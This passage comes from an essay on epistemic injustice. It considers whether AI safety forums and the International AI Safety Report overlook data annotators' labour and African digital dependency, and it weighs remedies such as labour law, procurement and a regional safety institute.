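Drafting rules can exclude a concept before any editor sees it. If a team accepted only peer-reviewed studies, it would lose most of the Data Workers' Inquiry, which includes documentaries, comics and podcasts. A template that started with what a finished model can do would have no place for harm done while people were making it. In a similar business example from Hormio, a company leaves suppliers' working conditions off the checklists it writes for its brand managers.

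Such a rule isn't a refusal when someone first writes it. Hormio argues that an organisation is negligent if its design has led to harm through ignorance and it doesn't review that design. The same test works for a forum over several editions. If annotators point out what the form excludes, and the team keeps the form as it is without giving a reason, the omission starts to look like the team's own refusal, even if every editor is as innocent as Ingrid.

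The team can't excuse its ignorance by saying that labour has never been its concern. Hormio points out that organisations revise their concerns all the time, so their current concerns don't settle whether they are to blame. She does excuse ignorance of matters defensibly outside an organisation's focus. But organisations have fewer excuses than individuals for not knowing things, because they can pay someone to find out.

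Under a consensus procedure, one member can block a phrase that all the others accept. The objector may understand the phrase well, so an omission from a consensus text is poor evidence of ignorance. Over time, however, the procedure can produce real ignorance, because members who expect an objection may stop proposing the idea, and newcomers may never hear of it. Hormio describes taboos that develop this way from a group's wish for unanimity, and thinks they reduce blame at least somewhat.

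Funding can produce ignorance even less visibly. A funder who pays only for model testing needn't have any opinion about annotators, but nobody will then have paid time to learn about them. According to Hormio, deciding to stay ignorant because knowledge costs too much is a moral choice as well as a financial one. If the funder also profits from cheap annotation, it has a motive, but critics would still need evidence that the motive made a difference, such as a proposal the funder turned down.

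### Who tried to tell a forum what

The sixth condition, thwarted contribution, concerns the speakers, and it groups the four editors differently. Gareth thwarts the annotators by refusing to learn their concept. Ingrid's ignorance also thwarts them, though she refused nothing. Helen understands them completely, but nothing they know reaches the report. Paul heard them out, but if he doesn't publish his reasons, readers won't learn that the question came up.

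Only Gareth's case is clearly contributory injustice. A rough test is whether a patient explanation would have changed the outcome. It might have done so with Gareth, if someone could have got him to listen. It would not change the mind of a trade official who already understands digital dependency and wants to protect his country's cloud companies. That official has a conflict of interest, so he commits a different kind of wrong, as does Daniel Blake's assessor on the cynical reading.

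A hearer's reply often shows whether they 've misunderstood a complaint or are willfully refusing it. People who misunderstand a complaint tend to answer a different one, such as by offering training to someone who asked for more control. People who understand it and have something to lose are more likely to contest the exact point that threatens them. When the moderators sued Meta, the company argued that it wasn't their employer, which suggests that it understood the claim well. But an official who understands a complaint about control may also offer training, because that is easier than giving up control.

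By this test, the public record contains no proven case of contributory injustice by a frontier-risk forum, because the Kenyan workers and lawyers took their complaints elsewhere and the Southern delegates in Geneva spoke to a United Nations meeting with a wider remit.

So few people may have tried because they weren't being heard. In a 2011 paper, Dotson described "testimonial smothering", in which speakers cut short what they say because their audience seems unable to understand it. Annotators might have decided that a safety institute wasn't worth writing to. To show this, critics would need somebody to say that she considered writing and gave up for that reason.

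A plainer explanation starts from Clanchy's observation that people often need a particular official to understand them only because that official controls something they need, such as a benefit or a visa. A frontier-risk forum controls no wages and can't order anyone to pay for therapy, so a sensible annotator would write to somebody else first. The forum does influence which harms officials come to regard as risks of AI, but researchers and campaigners have more reason than most annotators to spend time on that.

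The fading of "ghost work" from the *International AI Safety Report* between 2024 and 2026 is the nearest thing to a documented loss. Contributors can lose out this way without anyone turning them away. Medina (2022), in *Group agential epistemic injustice*, argues that marginalised groups suffer an injustice when others include their contributions but neutralise them by taking them up badly. A report that mentions annotators only as a cost of producing labels comes close to this description. But the team had narrowed the report's scope, and its members may have understood the harm as well as Helen does.

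The reviewers' comments on the 2026 edition could settle more than any further reading of the text. If one of the African or Indian organisations that reviewed it proposed including annotation labour or digital dependency and got no answer, critics would have their first real case. If the team replied with reasons, or if nobody raised the subject, the sixth condition would not be met for that edition. The organisations could publish their own comments without waiting for the forum.

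## Whether the charge helps the people it speaks for

If the next edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a page on data colonialism that credited Paola Ricaurte and the Katiba Institute as well as Couldry and Mejias, the critics would have won a good part of their argument. But data labellers in Nairobi would earn the same pay as before, the Kenyans whose irises Worldcoin scanned would have no share in the product, and the same few companies would own the computers.

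### The cheapest concession

David Ludwig, a philosopher of science at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, thinks research on epistemic injustice in general runs this risk. His paper on the subject is "It's a Shame That You Can't Afford Rent, But We Can Offer Epistemic Compensation" (Ludwig 2025), which he said he wrote mostly as self-therapy because he was struggling with his own scholarship.

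Clanchy sets out Ludwig's objection, the "challenge of distorting agendas". Attention is limited, so work on epistemic justice can crowd out work on material justice, which often affects people's livelihoods more directly. Powerful people who have to concede something also tend to offer recognition rather than resources, because recognition is the "cheapest" option. Ludwig takes that word from Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University.

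Recognition of a people's knowledge can even make money for someone else. In *Reclaiming Epistemic Diversity*, Ludwig, Gatti and Milberg Muñiz describe TrimSpa, an American weight-loss supplement with $43 million in revenue in 2004. When the US government moved to ban its herbal ingredient, the company switched to *Hoodia gordonii*, a plant that the San people of southern Africa had long used on hunting journeys. The San connection helped sell the product, but the San got nothing from the sales. A 2003 agreement entitled them to a share of royalties from a South African patent on an extract of the plant, but it didn't bind supplement makers.

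A forum could gain legitimacy from using the phrase "data colonialism", even though nobody is likely to make millions of dollars from it. Ludwig and colleagues call this "symbolic inclusion". They point out that an institution can include marginalised people's knowledge without giving any of those people positions of power.

Inviting people to take part doesn't solve this if they first have to accept the institution's framing. In November 2015 a mining dam broke in Brazil and spilled 60 million tons of toxic waste along the Rio Doce. Under Brazilian water policy, everyone concerned was supposed to be able to take part in managing the river. But as Ludwig and El-Hani report in *Transformative Transdisciplinarity* (2025), participants had to treat the river as a "natural resource system", which left no place for the Krenak people's understanding of it as a living ancestor, Watú. Similarly,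 a forum might invite Kenyan annotators but frame the session around how to secure a reliable supply of labels.

The critics can reply that they asked forums to use the concept of digital dependency, not just mention it. A forum that used it would ask how long a hospital could keep working after its AI supplier withdrew. This is a fair reply, but even if the forum learned that the hospital could last only two days, the hospital would still need another supplier.

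The worry about competition for attention seems less serious here. Philosophers' writing about hermeneutics didn't stop the Kenyan moderators' lawyers from working. But small organisations that do several jobs at once do face this competition. A legal group in Nairobi that spends a month commenting on a risk report has a month less for its cases.

### Who gets into the room

Táíwò begins *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* with a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes instead. He flinched, though he thought the offer was innocent and well meant.

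He criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. In Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), he argues that this habit caricatures marginalised people, gives too much power to the elites among them, and weakens relationships between people with common aims. He calls it "elite capture" when a few well-placed members of a group come to stand for all of it.

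The people an injustice affects most are usually absent from the rooms where it is discussed. College of the Holy Cross' *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), which announced a talk by Táíwò, says they are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or among the 44 per cent of people without internet access (a share that has since fallen). A frontier-risk forum that wanted African views would probably invite a minister, a professor or the director of a charity. Any of them might speak well about data colonialism without having labelled an image, and the minister might be promoting outsourcing. Even the labellers have computers and internet access, unlike many of the people an automated welfare system could turn away.

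Táíwò grants that deference responds to "real, morally weighty experiences of being put down, ignored, sidelined, or silenced," a remark The Philosopher uses to introduce his essay. But he would rather build institutions that gather information and redistribute power. His example is Flint, Michigan, where state officials insisted that the city's contaminated water was safe. Residents, who needed the lead removed more than they needed admiration for their perspective, worked with outside scientists to test the water themselves.

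### When being understood decides who gets what

Flint also supports the other side. Clanchy cites the philosopher Michael Doan's account of why officials ignored the residents' complaints. Michigan's governor had appointed emergency managers to run the city because it was short of money, and the law in effect treated a city's financial trouble as a sign that its people couldn't govern themselves. The managers therefore gave too little credence to reports of bad water. Their opinion of the residents mattered so much because the managers controlled the water supply.

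Clanchy's answer to Ludwig generalises from cases like this. In "hermeneutical gatekeeping", someone controls a good that a person needs and will grant it only after she has made something about herself understood. Wealthy people would find it strange to call being able to pay for food a distraction from eating. Similarly, where people must explain themselves to get an income, asylum or medical treatment, anyone who cares about those goods has reason to care whether officials understand the applicants.

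This also answers a complaint in Táíwò's book *Elite Capture*, that philosophers treat unfairness in conversation as a special ideological kind of injustice, separate from the ordinary kinds. Clanchy replies that calling an injustice "epistemic" may only indicate what people have to do to get what they need, which for some is paying, for others waiting and for others explaining.

Most proposed remedies try to make the gatekeeper understand. Clanchy suggests removing the gatekeeper or bypassing them. If everyone received a generous basic income, Carmita Wood wouldn't have had to explain to an official why she had left her job. Where no government will agree to that, a local mutual aid group might support someone in her position for a while. Unlike teaching, these methods work even when the gatekeeper refuses to learn. Dotson's remedy for contributory injustice was to get hearers to enter other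 people's worlds, which she admitted was difficult.

Clanchy thinks some gatekeeping is unavoidable. A woman who wants a court to punish her harasser will always have to explain to somebody what he did.

The moderators' case against Meta fits Clanchy's account well, because they needed a judge to understand their work before they could pursue Meta as their employer. But a frontier-risk forum cannot grant wages or damages, so Clanchy's reply defends the study of contributory injustice more clearly than it defends the charge against the forums. Critics still have to show how a chapter in a risk report could change someone's contract or pay. The effect can be direct for digital dependency, since officials may consult the report before deciding whether to restrict open-weight models, but it is indirect for annotators' wages.

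### Through the forum or round it

Some of the measures that would help depend on a forum understanding the concepts, and others don't:

| Measure | Who has to act | Does the forum have to understand? | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding deployment harms to risk assessments | Report writers, safety institutes | Yes | What officials count as an AI risk |
| Adding supply-chain labour to risk assessments | Safety institutes, developers | Yes | Evidence on how annotators' conditions affect safeguards |
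| Labour law | Governments, courts, inspectors | No | Pay, health protection, who counts as the employer |
| Data law | Legislatures, regulators | No | Who may take data, and on what terms |
| Public procurement | Ministries, hospitals | No | Notice, testing rights, ease of leaving |
| A regional safety institute | The African Union and its members | No | Who produces the evidence |

The measures that go through a forum take little effort. An institute testing a model's safeguards could ask the developer how many seconds raters had for each answer and whether they could report a faulty instruction. It could do this without becoming a labour inspectorate. The answers would show whether rushed work was a safety problem, though they might not raise anyone's pay.

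Labour and data law can change pay and ownership directly, and both are already changing without the forums, through the ILO's platform convention and the Kenyan courts. Procurement gets less attention, but a health ministry that buys an AI service could demand several months' notice of withdrawal, its records in a format another supplier can use, and the right to run its own tests. It could also ask how the supplier's contractors treat annotators. A contract can't override an export order from Washington, so the ministry would still need a fallback, such as an open-weight model on its own machines. Small countries also have little bargaining power alone, but the African Union's members could buy AI services jointly, as they ordered Covid vaccines in 2021.

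Orembo's regional safety institute would also work through the African Union, building on its data policy framework and continental AI strategy. She argues that representation in existing forums is not enough for Africa, because delegates without their own test results have to rely on other people's. Kenya's Communications Authority already supervises new AI applications in a regulatory sandbox, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. She also sees an opportunity at the United Nations, whose secretariat will rely on outsiders for background work between Global Dialogues.

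This is close to what Táíwò admired in Flint. An African institute wouldn't need permission to test a released model on Tigrinya medical instructions, and other assessors would find it hard to ignore a list of dangerous mistranslations. Testing models before release would be harder, because existing institutes get that access through voluntary arrangements with developers, who could refuse a new institute.

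The institute would also have gatekeepers. Clanchy expects gatekeepers to misunderstand people from their own social group less, because they share more concepts with them. But an African Union official in Addis Ababa and a labeller in Nairobi may have little in common beyond living in Africa. Unless labellers had some say in what the institute studied, Táíwò's worry about elites would apply to it as much as to a summit. The institute would also mainly study how AI systems behave in African settings, so it might do nothing about wages or ownership.

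Bypassing a forum leaves its members as ignorant as before. That may not matter much to a content moderator who has won her case, but it matters more to a clinic in Dakar if those members then advise governments to restrict the open-weight model the clinic depends on.

### Who does the teaching

A forum that accepted the charge would need people to teach it the concepts. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain 2016) describes how such teaching can become exploitative, when privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. The work is usually unpaid, takes time from other things, and often achieves nothing because the people who asked don't believe the answer. Even when the people who asked do believe it, they tend to get the credit for having learned.

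Refusing to explain can also harm the person asked. In one of Berenstain's examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her not to. A white acquaintance asks Amina why she was so rude. She can do the tiring work of explaining how white people have historically treated Black women's bodies, or she can decline and risk being seen as the stereotypical angry Black woman.

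A small organisation faces a milder version of this bind in a public consultation. If it sends comments, it may be working free for a much richer body. If it doesn't, the forum can say that it asked and heard no objection. This usually isn't exploitation in Berenstain's sense, because nobody coerces the organisation, and Berenstain accepts that people can freely choose to teach. But the burden of teaching varies a great deal. It is far heavier for a moderator with PTSD who describes the videos again for a panel of experts than for a professor who explains Quijano.

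The charge can add to this burden because marginalised people see the gaps in common concepts best, which can seem to make them mainly responsible for closing those gaps. The Cardiff blog post *EPISTEMIC INJUSTICE* calls this conclusion "admittedly perverse". A forum can avoid acting on it by reading published work before asking anyone to explain, paying those it does ask, and telling them what changed as a result. The Data Workers' Inquiry has already published a good deal of this explanation and paid the workers for it.

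Some people may prefer not to teach at all. Berenstain quotes the writer Hannah Giorgis, who advises against explaining one's humanity to people committed to denying it: "invest in your community instead". Sharing knowledge can also harm those who share it. Ludwig and colleagues note that when an Indigenous community tells biologists about a vulnerable species, officials may use the information to justify banning the hunting or fishing that the community lives on. Similarly, if annotators explained to outsiders how they protect one another from impossible quotas, the next version of the software might stop them from doing so.

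A concept that annotators keep private can't support the charge, but that would be a poor reason for them to publish it. They have to decide whether helping a risk assessor understand it is worth what they might lose, and university critics, who have less to lose, shouldn't decide for them.

### What supporters answer

Ludwig still wants philosophers to pursue epistemic justice. He proposes an "active alignment account", in which they have to work at connecting it with social justice instead of assuming that one brings the other. According to a summary he reposted, he isn't reducing injustice to economic inequality, since recognition and representation count as well as distribution.

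Others think the objection wrongly separates political struggles from struggles over knowledge. Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, asks how struggles that are mainly political can also be collective struggles for recognition and self-determination in matters of knowledge. Clanchy adds that deciding what deserves limited attention is arguably itself a question of epistemic justice. If only funders and professors decide whether wages or concepts matter more, they leave out the people with the most at stake.

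Supporters can also point to movements that pursued both. Amílcar Cabral led the war for independence from Portugal in Guinea and Cabo Verde. Defeating the Portuguese army was still the priority in 1972, but he argued that independence wouldn't bring cultural liberation unless people also challenged the supposed superiority of the colonisers' culture. An agronomist trained in Lisbon, he wanted his country to use science as well as Indigenous culture, partly so that it could feed itself.

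The Nairobi moderators' union is a smaller example. Its founders saw moderation and data labelling as one occupation, and this idea helped them organise across rival companies before any risk assessor had heard of it. This is a strong reply to the objection that people who need money have little use for concepts. It supports the charge against the forums less well, because the workers used their concept without a forum's help.
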